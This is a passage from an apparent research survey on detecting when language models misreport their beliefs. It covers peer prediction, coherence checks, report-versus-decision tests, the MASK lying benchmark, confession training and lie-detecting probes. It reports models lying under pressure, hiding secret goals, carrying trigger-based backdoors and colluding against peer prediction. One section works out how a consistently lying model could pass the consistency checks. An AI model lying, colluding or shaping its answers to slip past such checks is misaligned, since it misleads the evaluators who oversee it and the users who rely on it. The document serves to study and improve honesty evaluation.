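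The result didn't carry over well to other models. On the same questions, sycophancy changed little in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size, although Qwen started with less of it. Sycophancy fell in Phi-3, but only when the researchers used the correct answers to choose a version saved before the model settled on a single response. In conversations over several turns, all five models held their positions longer after training, and the improvement was statistically significant for three of them. When correct answers are available, training on examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant worked slightly better than the truth serum and used about an eightieth of the computing power.

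### Can a weak model catch a strong one lying?

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, compare different participants instead of samples from one prompt, and their method works on long written answers. Two participants answer a question, and a third model, the expert, estimates how probable the second participant's exact answer is, first without seeing the first participant's answer and then after reading it. The first participant's score is

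ln P(second answer | first answer) − ln P(second answer)

For instance, if reading the first answer raises the probability of the second from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is ln 2.5, or +0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the score is −0.69. Every participant takes both roles, and the program adds up the scores over all pairs and experts. To help the expert, the prompt also includes both participants' answers to earlier questions.

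The idea is that an honest, well-informed answer contains information about the world, and therefore about what other informed participants will write. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the best response to honest peers when everyone starts from the same assumptions about how answers relate. With different starting assumptions, honesty is still approximately the best response if the groups of participants and experts are large and varied enough.

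Researchers tested peer prediction as a training reward. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the only expert was a model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of Llama's size. Having a model judge each answer directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

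The gap was also large when Qiu and colleagues used the scores only to tell honest participants from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A false witness does far more damage to the predictions of a juror who has to rely on witnesses than to those of a juror who can solve the case alone, and so gets a much lower score.

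That explanation implies that a strong expert is a poor choice, and the data support this. The correlation between scores and whether individual answers were correct was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.24. Across models and topics, the correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

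The method is not very reliable for judging a single suspicious answer. When the researchers compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of the questions, depending on the models. Most of the deceptive participants had instructions to give convincing false answers to every question. The researchers found a similar pattern in one test of a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people. They did not test a model that answers nearly everything honestly but lies about one subject.

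Collusion is the main unsolved problem. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher than deceptive ones when only one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. A much weaker expert gave better results, though they were inconsistent when three of the four were deceptive. The proofs cover the case where one participant lies and the others are honest, and Qiu and colleagues leave protection against coordinated lying to future research.

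Collusion is likely to be a problem for an evaluator who suspects one particular model of lying. If she uses several copies of that model as participants, their shared training may lead them all to tell the same lie, even if they can't communicate. Using models from other developers would make this less likely, but those models might not know what the suspected model knows.

### Is it still the same respondent?

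All these guarantees assume that the respondent tries to maximize the score. A model that was never trained on the score has no evident reason to do so. Training can give it that tendency, but it also changes the model whose beliefs the evaluator set out to measure.

Suppose the engineer trains her coding model with a truth-serum reward on questions about other programs, and it then reports the flaw it had previously denied. The training may have removed a habit of telling her what she wanted to hear. Or it may have changed how the model examines code, or made it more likely to report flaws whether or not they exist. In the last two cases, the first answer could have been an honest mistake.

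She can still learn something if she trains a copy and keeps the original. Neither the truth serum nor peer prediction uses an answer key, so the training gives the copy no facts about her program. If the copy then identifies the exact line with the flaw, and doesn't invent flaws in clean programs, the original probably had most of the knowledge needed to find the flaw. That would make it more plausible that the original lied, but it wouldn't show that the original had noticed the flaw when it answered.

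The reward also applies only to the questions used in training. A model could learn not to defer to users' opinions about world capitals and still mislead the engineer about its own work, where no score has penalized it for doing so. Cooke's calibration questions have the same weakness.

The engineer could avoid changing the model by using peer-prediction scores only to evaluate it, as Qiu and colleagues did in their tests with much weaker experts. But the proofs would then give her no assurance, because the model wouldn't be trying to earn the score. She would have to treat the method as a lie detector and measure its error rate on models she knows are lying, about subjects like hers. She could at least check whether the model's answers are consistent with one another without assuming that it is pursuing any particular reward.

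## Do a model's reported probabilities agree with each other and with its choices?

An evaluator can compare a model's report with its other answers and its actions, since she can't look up the belief itself. If several numbers express the same belief, they should obey the rules of probability, a property called coherence. If the model also acts on that belief, its choices should fit the numbers.

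### Probabilities that should fit together

The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. Two claims together (a conjunction) can't be more probable than either claim alone. By the law of total probability, the probability of a claim X must also equal its average over the possible cases z, weighted by how likely each case is:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

Suppose the engineer asks the model about its program in separate fresh contexts and gets these answers:

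- The program has a flaw: 20%
- The program has no flaw: 70%
- The program uses an outdated library: 50%
- The program has a flaw if the library is outdated: 60%
- The program has a flaw if the library is up to date: 10%

The first two answers add up to 90% instead of 100%. The last three imply that the chance of a flaw is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35%, not the 20% the model gave. They also imply a 30% chance that the program has both an outdated library and a flaw, which is higher than the model's 20% for any flaw at all. If the model sold bets at these prices, a buyer could pay 20 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is a flaw and 70 cents for one worth $1 if there isn't. The buyer would always collect $1 for 90 cents, so the model would lose 10 cents either way.

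As with conflicting readouts, the numbers alone don't reveal which one is wrong, or whether the model has a single belief at all.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, ran checks like these on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. Many of the sums did not, and the errors followed the same pattern as in people. The larger model in each family was more coherent, but no model was perfectly coherent.

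Their explanation allows for a coherent belief behind the incoherent answers. In the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment, a person imagines N instances of a situation, counts how often the event happens, and then pulls the result towards 50%. If θ is the underlying belief and β is the strength of the pull, the average report is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, the formula becomes 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying beliefs are 20% for rain, 10% for cold without rain, and 30% for rain or cold. The model will then report 26%, 18% and 34%, and the first two will add up to 10 points more than the third. A rival theory based on random noise fits the models' answers about as well, but it also assumes coherent underlying probabilities. Incoherent reports therefore don't prove that a model has no belief.

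Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks to forecasts of real events. They scored each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives p to a claim and q to its negation, the score is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Probabilities of 50% and 60% for a statement and its negation score 0.010, while 89% and 1% score 0.057. Both sums are ten points away from 100%, but the penalty is larger for errors near certainty. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 0.01 or worse on 58% of negation pairs drawn from forecasting websites and 52% of those drawn from news articles.

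Less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate, though this depended on which consistency rule was tested. Violations of the rule P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B) correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For violations of the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The study compared only a small number of forecasters, and stronger models may be better at both forecasting and staying consistent.

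Consistency can also improve without any gain in accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, neither its accuracy nor its performance on other checks reliably improved. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and total-probability checks without reporting anything it knows. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes several studies in which training made models more coherent. If a model has learned to produce consistent probabilities, their consistency is weaker evidence that they reflect its beliefs.

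### Coherence in current models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on the law of total probability, using cases that they had to infer from evidence. One problem concerned a textile plant that might close. Several sources had reported on it, and each source was either careful or careless. From the track records and reports, the correct probability that one newspaper was careful was 25.8%. The correct probability of closure was 11.4% if the newspaper was careful and 37.4% if it was careless, so the overall probability was

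0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the weighted averages of its other answers by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. In log-odds, the average gaps were 0.08 and 0.12, compared with 0.26 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.37 for the small Claude Haiku 5.5.

Some problems were simple calculations with every probability stated in the prompt, and all seven models were almost perfectly coherent on the simplest of these. That is more evidence of good arithmetic than of belief. Problems that used phrases such as "most sources are careful" are more informative because the models had to supply their own numbers. In the hardest group of these, the average gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Haiku.

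Potash also repeated some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 had the same average gap as Gemini, but its gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while Gemini's contradictions persisted. Averaging answers across the wordings would therefore reduce GLM 5.3's gaps but would not remove Gemini's contradictions.

In every model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the weighted average went with larger errors (correlations from 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. When the gap was large, Gemini's weighted average was closer to the truth than its direct answer in 64% of cases, while for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answer was usually closer. So there is no general rule about which of two conflicting reports to trust.

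Coherence also depends on how the probabilities are obtained. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked models whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the sum was off by 0.293 on average when the researchers used token probabilities and by 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities. In 196 of 480 pairs, the token probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. For Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sum was off by only 0.064, but its probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-5 was almost perfectly coherent on negations.

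A model's reported confidence may not behave like a probability. Probabilities for mutually exclusive answers should total no more than 100%, but *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports totals of roughly 198% to 315% across four such answers when each was presented as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when each was presented as the user's. These totals suggest that the models rated how convincing each answer looked by itself instead of dividing their confidence among the four.

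### Comparing reports with decisions

A model's reported probabilities could agree with each other but be unrelated to its behavior. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared reported probabilities with decisions. The researchers gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate context, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. Using separate contexts kept the model from adjusting its choice to match its report, as people may do.

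Yamin and colleagues set two conditions for treating the report as the belief behind the decision. The first is that the report should sum up everything the model knows about the outcome. Let p be the reported probability, a the action, and θ the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. The condition is

P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p)

Once we know the model's report, knowing its action should not help us predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, diagnoses the disease in 50 of them and rules it out in the other 50. If 22 of the first group and 8 of the second are ill, the reports are perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients have the disease. But the risk was 44% in the first group and 16% in the second, so the model used information in its decisions that it left out of its reports. If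 25 patients in each group had been ill, the reports would have been too low but would still have met the condition, because the risk would have been the same in both groups.

The other condition is that choices should move in step with the report. With only two actions, the model should diagnose the disease at least as often when it reports a higher probability. With three, each action a gets a value d(a), which measures how much better the action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. If q(a | p) is the share of cases in which the model chooses action a after reporting p, then

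Σ q(a | p) d(a)

should never fall as p rises, and should rise whenever the shares change. Suppose d is 0 for ruling out the disease, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. At a low reported risk, the model chooses these actions 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, which gives a total of 0.20. At a higher reported risk, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, and the total rises to 0.45.

Neither condition requires the evaluator to know the model's utility function, meaning how good or bad it considers each result. If u(a, θ) is the utility of an action given the outcome, the action's expected utility is

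p × u(a, 1) + (1 − p) × u(a, 0)

The patient's details enter this formula only through p. Whatever the utilities are, the model has the same reasons for each action when two patients have the same p, so any remaining variation in its choices should be unrelated to the patients' details. To test the condition on choices, the researchers search for values of d that would make the total rise, and the model fails only if there are none. The model may choose somewhat randomly, as long as better actions become more likely.

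Yamin and colleagues assume that utility depends only on the action and the outcome. Suppose a model diagnoses older patients more readily because it places more value on treating them. Its actions could then reveal something about who is ill, even if its reports were sincere. The researchers count such a tendency as part of the model's belief because behaviour alone can't separate beliefs from preferences, and without this assumption any pattern of choices would pass the test.

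### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four tasks, using 200 cases per task and five repetitions. Two tasks used real patient data, on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probability networks that a pediatric expert had built for babies and children with a fever or persistent crying.

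All 16 pairings of model and task failed the first condition. To measure how much information the reported probabilities left out, the researchers trained a program to predict the disease from them, then added the model's action as an input and measured how much the program's error fell.

| Model | Average fall in prediction error | Tasks with strictly rising choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
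| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The action clearly improved the prediction in only half of the pairings, so some of the failures mattered little in practice. The average improvement was largest for heart disease, at 16.3%. Recalibrating the reports against the true outcomes did not remove the failures.

Choices moved in step with the reports more often. They rose strictly with the reports in 9 of the 16 pairings, and in 6 others the data were consistent with choices that never moved in the opposite direction. The only clear violation was Llama on the fever task. However, choices that change little are weak evidence. A model that chose the same action for every patient would violate neither condition, because its actions would reveal nothing.

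Yamin and colleagues also checked the law of total probability by asking models for a patient's risk with and without an extra fact about the patient. The models were usually much less coherent than a statistical program trained on the true rates. No model was consistently best, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one, so an evaluator can't substitute one kind of test for the other.

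### One belief behind many answers

A model can fail the first condition without holding anything back. If its underlying estimate is 34% for one patient and 26% for another, and it rounds both to 30%, its decisions may still reflect the difference. Random variation between contexts would have the same effect, because the action would then provide information about the estimate that was lost in the report.

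In a follow-up paper, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treated each answer as a noisy measurement of one hidden belief. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. The models gave probability judgments on three of the questions and made decisions on the other 13. The researchers then used a statistical model to infer a single number for each case from some of the answers, and predicted the remaining answers from that number.

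For the most capable models, the inferred number ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of the other answers combined. This is encouraging for evaluators who can only ask a direct question, though the models had no obvious reason to mislead anyone in these tasks.

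Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in three ways. They told the model to act if the probability was above one third, told it that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or presented acting as a bet that would win two points or lose one. All three imply the same threshold for someone who maximizes expected points. Weaker models often took the bet only at a higher probability, but GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to the stated threshold throughout. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) suggests measuring a model's confidence by how much it stakes in a mock market. For weaker models, the stake would partly measure their reaction to gambling.

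When a model reasons before answering, a report and a decision elicited in separate contexts may disagree because the model reached a different conclusion in each, then faithfully reported one and acted on the other. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

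### Betting and declining to answer

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much larger gaps between models' reports and actions in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They first offered seven models a bet on a fair coin at a market price that implied a 25% or 75% chance of heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models bet perfectly. They then asked the models for probabilities on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and, separately, had them bet at the market's odds. No model bet in the direction of its own probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet the other way on most questions.

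A model could reasonably change its estimate after seeing the market price, but this should rarely reverse its bet. If a model estimates that an event has an 80% chance and the market price implies 60%, it might revise its estimate to 70%. It should then bet less than before, but still on the event happening.

In other tests, the models often failed to use a reliable search tool when their confidence was low, or gave up confident answers when a user objected. Better calibration was only weakly correlated with more consistent behaviour across the experiments, with an average correlation of 0.17. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that a model can act consistently on badly calibrated probabilities, or state well-calibrated ones and act against them. Pal and colleagues consider it plausible that the readouts miss the confidence that guides the model's actions, or that there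 is no stable confidence to find. Smolin and Wilder's results make the second explanation less likely for the strongest recent models, at least on simpler decisions.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining to answer and a penalty of λ points for a mistake. A model with confidence c should answer only if

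c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The confidence threshold for answering is 91% when the penalty is 10 and 99% when it is 100. The models almost never declined, even at the highest penalties. On a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67%, but when the penalty was 10 or more, its decisions matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. The models scored higher when software applied the threshold to their stated confidence, so their stated confidence contained useful information that they had not acted on.

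Other evidence suggests that models do use confidence when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured four models' confidence on 1,000 questions, then repeated the questions with an option to decline. Low confidence in the first round predicted declining in the second much better than the question's difficulty or subject did. Stated confidence helped predict declining even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. They also changed Gemma 3 27B's internal activations. The model declined less often after changes meant to raise its confidence and more often after changes meant to lower it. However, the researchers derived these changes by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer over declining with cases where it did not, so the changes may also have directly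 affected its willingness to decline.

The two studies are compatible if models act on confidence but handle penalties badly. Wang and colleagues required models to work out a confidence threshold from the penalty, while Kumaran and colleagues either told models to decline when unsure or gave them a threshold. A model that ignores penalties fails Wang and colleagues' test even if its reported confidence is sincere, so it helps that Yamin and colleagues make no assumption about how much weight a model gives to being wrong.

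A model's stated confidence might also agree with its actions because both reflect its commitment to an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that stated confidence partly describes this commitment. If so, a model might report high confidence and refuse to change its answer regardless of how likely the answer is to be right.

### How a false report can pass

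Yamin and colleagues stress that passing their test means only that the evidence does not refute the model's report, since a model skilled enough at deception could also pass.

A model can meet both conditions even when it lies in a simple way. Suppose it always halves its real estimate of the chance of disease, so it reports 40% when it believes 80%. It diagnoses the disease whenever its real estimate is above 50%, and so whenever its report is above 25%. Each report corresponds to exactly one real estimate, so once we know the report, knowing the action adds no information about the outcome. Diagnoses also become more common as the reports rise. When the model reports 40% and diagnoses the disease, it looks like an honest doctor who believes the risk is 40% and is very worried about missing a case.

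Coherence checks don't detect this lie either. If the model reports 40% for "disease" and 60% for "no disease", the two add up to 100%. Halving the risk for every type of patient also halves the weighted average, so the law of total probability still holds.

An evaluator could set the payoffs herself, for example by telling the model to diagnose the disease only if the probability of disease is above 50%. If the model then diagnosed the disease in a patient for whom it had reported 40%, its report and its action would conflict. But a model that was hiding its real estimate could avoid the conflict by acting on the false 40%. Eliciting the report and the diagnosis in separate contexts would not prevent this, because the model could work out the same false figure from the patient's details each time.

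## Can elicitation show that a model is saying what it does not believe?

A model that gives the same false figure every time will pass any check that compares its answers under one set of conditions. But many lies depend on the situation, so an evaluator can ask a question when the model has no reason to mislead anyone, ask it again when it does, and compare the answers. If the coding model says in a neutral conversation that its program probably has a flaw, but denies it when a contract depends on a clean report, the first answer is evidence of its belief and the second looks like a lie.

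### Asking twice

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 tests of this kind. Most concern a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). Each has a human-written pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. The prompt might ask the model to invent statistics, continue a draft that already contains a falsehood, or stand by a false claim it has just made.

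To establish what a model believes about a yes-or-no fact, the researchers follow a fixed procedure:

- They ask a direct question three times, for example whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths.
- If the three answers agree, they ask two related questions once each.
- If all five answers fit together, they treat the direct answer as the model's belief. Otherwise they record that it has no belief.

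For numerical facts, the researchers rely only on the three repetitions. In about 27% of the examples, the developer's instructions state the fact, so the researchers skip the neutral questions and assume the model believes it.

Another model then extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. A reply counts as a lie only if the tested model has a settled belief and the reply contradicts it. Evasive replies don't count. Sincere mistakes don't count either, because the comparison ignores the true answer.

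Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. Among the ten whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of the examples, GPT-4o lied in 44.5%, and Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to know more facts but lie more (training compute had rank correlations of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty). *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that most newer models still fit this pattern, but two were much more honest than it predicts.

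The researchers checked the grading in two ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4% of them; the other verdicts were wrong or debatable. They also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its previous answer had been true. Its replies matched the verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases. This supports the labels, but it isn't independent evidence of what GPT-4o believed when it lied, because a model can compare its earlier answer with what it would say now, which largely repeats the original comparison.

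### What the scores count

The usual honesty score is 100 minus the percentage of lies, so a model gains from being evasive or having no stable beliefs. Suppose that on 100 questions a model is honest 45 times, lies 25 times, evades 15 times and has no belief 15 times. Its score is 75, although it lied in 25 of the 70 cases (36%) where it held a belief and gave a clear answer. A model whose neutral answers were always inconsistent would score 100. This matters because evasion and missing beliefs make up 25–35% of the results on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard.

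The measured rate of lying also depends on the number of attempts. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a widely available version of the test, lets users repeat the pressured question and record a lie if any reply is a lie. With ten attempts, a model that lies 10% of the time would be recorded as lying in 65% of cases.

Newer models score much higher. On Scale Labs' 500 private examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3, while the best score on the leaderboard in October 2026 was 96.3. But progress has been uneven. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of an Anthropic report, lists 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview on MASK, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 found that model less honest than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Developer instructions could steer it to write that the moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, it recognized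 that such claims were false but judged them "low-harm".

A model playing a role may deceive nobody, even when it writes an essay in character about alien pyramid-builders. Ren and colleagues tried to build an intention to mislead into every scenario, but they did not check for it in each reply. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a "rectified" version of MASK that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying. On this version, the dishonesty rate was 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI reported a rate of 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1 in 2025, above the company's limit of 50%. The models and datasets differ, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall comes from greater honesty and how much from the new rule on role-play.

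### What a structured protocol adds

MASK's neutral questions work well for finding out which answer a model prefers, but not how strongly. A chat model that leans only slightly towards "yes" may still say "yes" three times in a row. The two related questions catch some of these cases. An evaluator can catch more by defining the quantity exactly, asking for answers as probabilities, and using many wordings in fresh contexts, as described in earlier sections.

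Suppose the engineer defines a flaw as any bug that lets an outsider read customer data. Without a fixed definition, a model that admits to a flaw and later denies one might be using a stricter definition the second time. She writes twelve neutral versions of the question, some reversed, and converts each answer into the probability of a flaw. Then she adds the same pressure to all twelve by saying that the company will cancel the project if the report mentions a flaw. Here are invented results for two models.

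| | Twelve neutral answers | Average | Standard deviation | Average under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.88, 0.90, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.92, 0.92, 0.93, 0.93, 0.94, 0.94, 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Model A's answer fell by 0.87, more than forty times the spread of its neutral answers. Neither wording nor chance can plausibly explain a change of that size. The threat of cancellation is not evidence of whether the flaw exists, so the model had no good reason to revise its estimate. These results support the conclusion that the model lied.

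Model B gave the same denial, and pressure clearly affected its answer too, since 0.05 is below all twelve neutral answers. But it had no settled belief for the denial to contradict. An engineer would have accused the model of lying if she had asked only the version that produced 0.80, but would have thought it leaned towards "no flaw" all along if she had asked only the version that produced 0.30. She can conclude only that the model expressed more confidence in "no flaw" under pressure than in any of its neutral answers.

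Before seeing the answers a model gives under pressure, a researcher should decide how high the average of its neutral answers must be and how much spread to accept. If she chooses these limits afterwards, she can make almost any model look honest or dishonest. She can also test the limits on facts the model certainly knows and on invented quantities it can't know.

### Showing the model its own answer

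An evaluator often has a suspicious answer but no neutral one to compare it with. She can then show the model the question and answer in a fresh context and ask how likely the answer is to be correct.

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, tested this on three open models: Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. In each reply, the model answered a question and rated how likely the answer was to be true and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged. Another model read the reasoning and the answer, but not the ratings, and flagged deceptive replies. In some conditions the researchers asked for false answers, while in others only the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive.

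Qwen and GLM later rated, in a fresh context, the answers they had given when nobody had asked for a falsehood. They gave flagged answers average probabilities of 0.16 to 0.56, depending on the model and the set of scenarios, and unflagged answers 0.77 to 0.81. So the low ratings did not depend on the prompt that had produced the deception. However, the model could still see the answer and may have reacted to a weak argument in the text. A sincere guess, or an honest mistake that the model noticed on a second reading, would also get a low rating.

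The ratings models gave in their original replies also helped detect deception. The usual measure is AUROC, which here is the chance that a random deceptive answer gets a lower rating than a random non-deceptive one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Qwen's ratings of whether its answers were true scored 0.88 on one benchmark and 0.86 on questions from MASK, while GLM's scored 0.72 and 0.83. Qwen's ratings of how firmly it could defend its answers scored lower, at 0.73 and 0.72, so evaluators should ask whether an answer is true rather than how firmly the model can defend it. Asad and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.99, but that analysis mixes ordinary prompts with requests for false answers, so the ratings may partly have reflected the prompt.

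The method failed on some models that researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever the prompt contained a trigger, such as a woman's name or a morning timestamp. Without the trigger, these models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly. With a woman's name in the prompt, one version of Gemma and one of Qwen gave their false answers average probabilities of 0.84 and 0.87. Asad and colleagues say these models behave as though they believe the falsehoods. The training may instead have taught them to defend whatever they had just said. In either case, asking the same questions with and without the trigger reveals a contradiction that the probability ratings alone do not show.

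### Training a model to own up

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make a model's answer to "did you lie?" more trustworthy. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, correctly or incorrectly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been right.

Next they gave the model long tasks with a secret goal. In one, it acted as a tutor while trying to get the user's email address. The developer's instructions were to keep the goal secret. Before the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal. Afterwards it almost always admitted to one, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of runs where it had none. The resulting F1 score was 0.98, where 1 means the questioning caught every hidden goal and raised no false alarms. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

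One of their follow-up experiments bears directly on belief. Li and colleagues collected very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. Here the model's apparent belief and the truth pointed in opposite directions, so the researchers could train it to follow either:

| Training data | After its usual wrong answer, the model learns to say | After the correct answer, it learns to say | Effect on later admissions of hidden goals |
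|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the truth | "My response was false" | "My response was true" | Mostly disappeared |
| Matches the model's belief | "My response was true" | "My response was false" | Largely returned, though not fully |

Honesty spread to new situations mainly when the model learned to admit things that contradicted its own view. If the model had only learned to label facts correctly, the first version should have worked at least as well. This is some of the better evidence that a model's consistent answers reflect something that also affects its behaviour elsewhere, and not just a habit of wording. The model also had to learn to produce the false answers itself. When the researchers trained it only to comment on false answers already in the conversation, later questioning recovered no details of the hidden goals.

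The result is a weaker test of concealed beliefs, because the secret goals were in the prompt and the model only had to repeat an instruction. A goal learned in training might be harder to put into words. The study's training also made the model less likely to follow a developer's instruction when it conflicted with a user's (61% of the time, down from 72%). Some confessions may therefore have come from ignoring the order to keep quiet, although Li and colleagues doubt this was the main cause.

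An evaluator can avoid changing the model she is testing by training a copy and asking it about the original's transcript. This still worked much better than questioning an untrained model, but the copy recovered fewer details and was more easily misled by an innocent cover story in the prompt.

### Looking inside for a lie

All these methods rely on something the model says. A probe of the model's internal activations might detect a lie even if every answer is false. To train a probe, researchers need labeled examples, so they first have to define what counts as a lie.

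von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compare statements with the model's default belief, which is the answer it gives consistently as its ordinary assistant, with no role to play and no incentive to mislead. They ask each question five times with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and keep only those that the model answers correctly. Anything that contradicts the default belief then counts as a lie, even if the model is playing a flat-earther and the claim suits the part. This is the opposite of xAI's choice. Von Klinski and colleagues made it for safety reasons, since a user can come to the same harm from a false claim whatever led the model to make it. (Whether playing a role changes what a model believes is a question for the next section.)

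Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model believes to be false in the context where it makes them. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, and a knowing falsehood can even turn out to be true. They accept three kinds of evidence of belief:

- The conversation contains clear evidence, such as a test result that the model has just read.
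- The model says the opposite once the researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
- The model could not have done well in its training without learning the fact.

The second is the two-step test. The third doesn't depend on the model's answers, so it is useful when the neutral answer is suspect, but it requires detailed knowledge of how the model was trained.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on up to about 153,000 conversations, labelled mainly using the first kind of evidence. They then tested the probes on lies that no reader could identify from the text. Two specially trained models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one and false for the other. With the reasoning removed, the best probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest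 denials. The two models also differed in their training, so the probe could have detected something other than dishonesty, but this is less likely because it was trained on other conversations.

Even with error rates this low, most of the denials the probe flags can be honest if lies are rare. If one denial in 100 is a lie, then among 10,000 denials the probe would catch 94 of the 100 lies and also flag 297 honest denials. Only 24% of the flagged denials would be lies.

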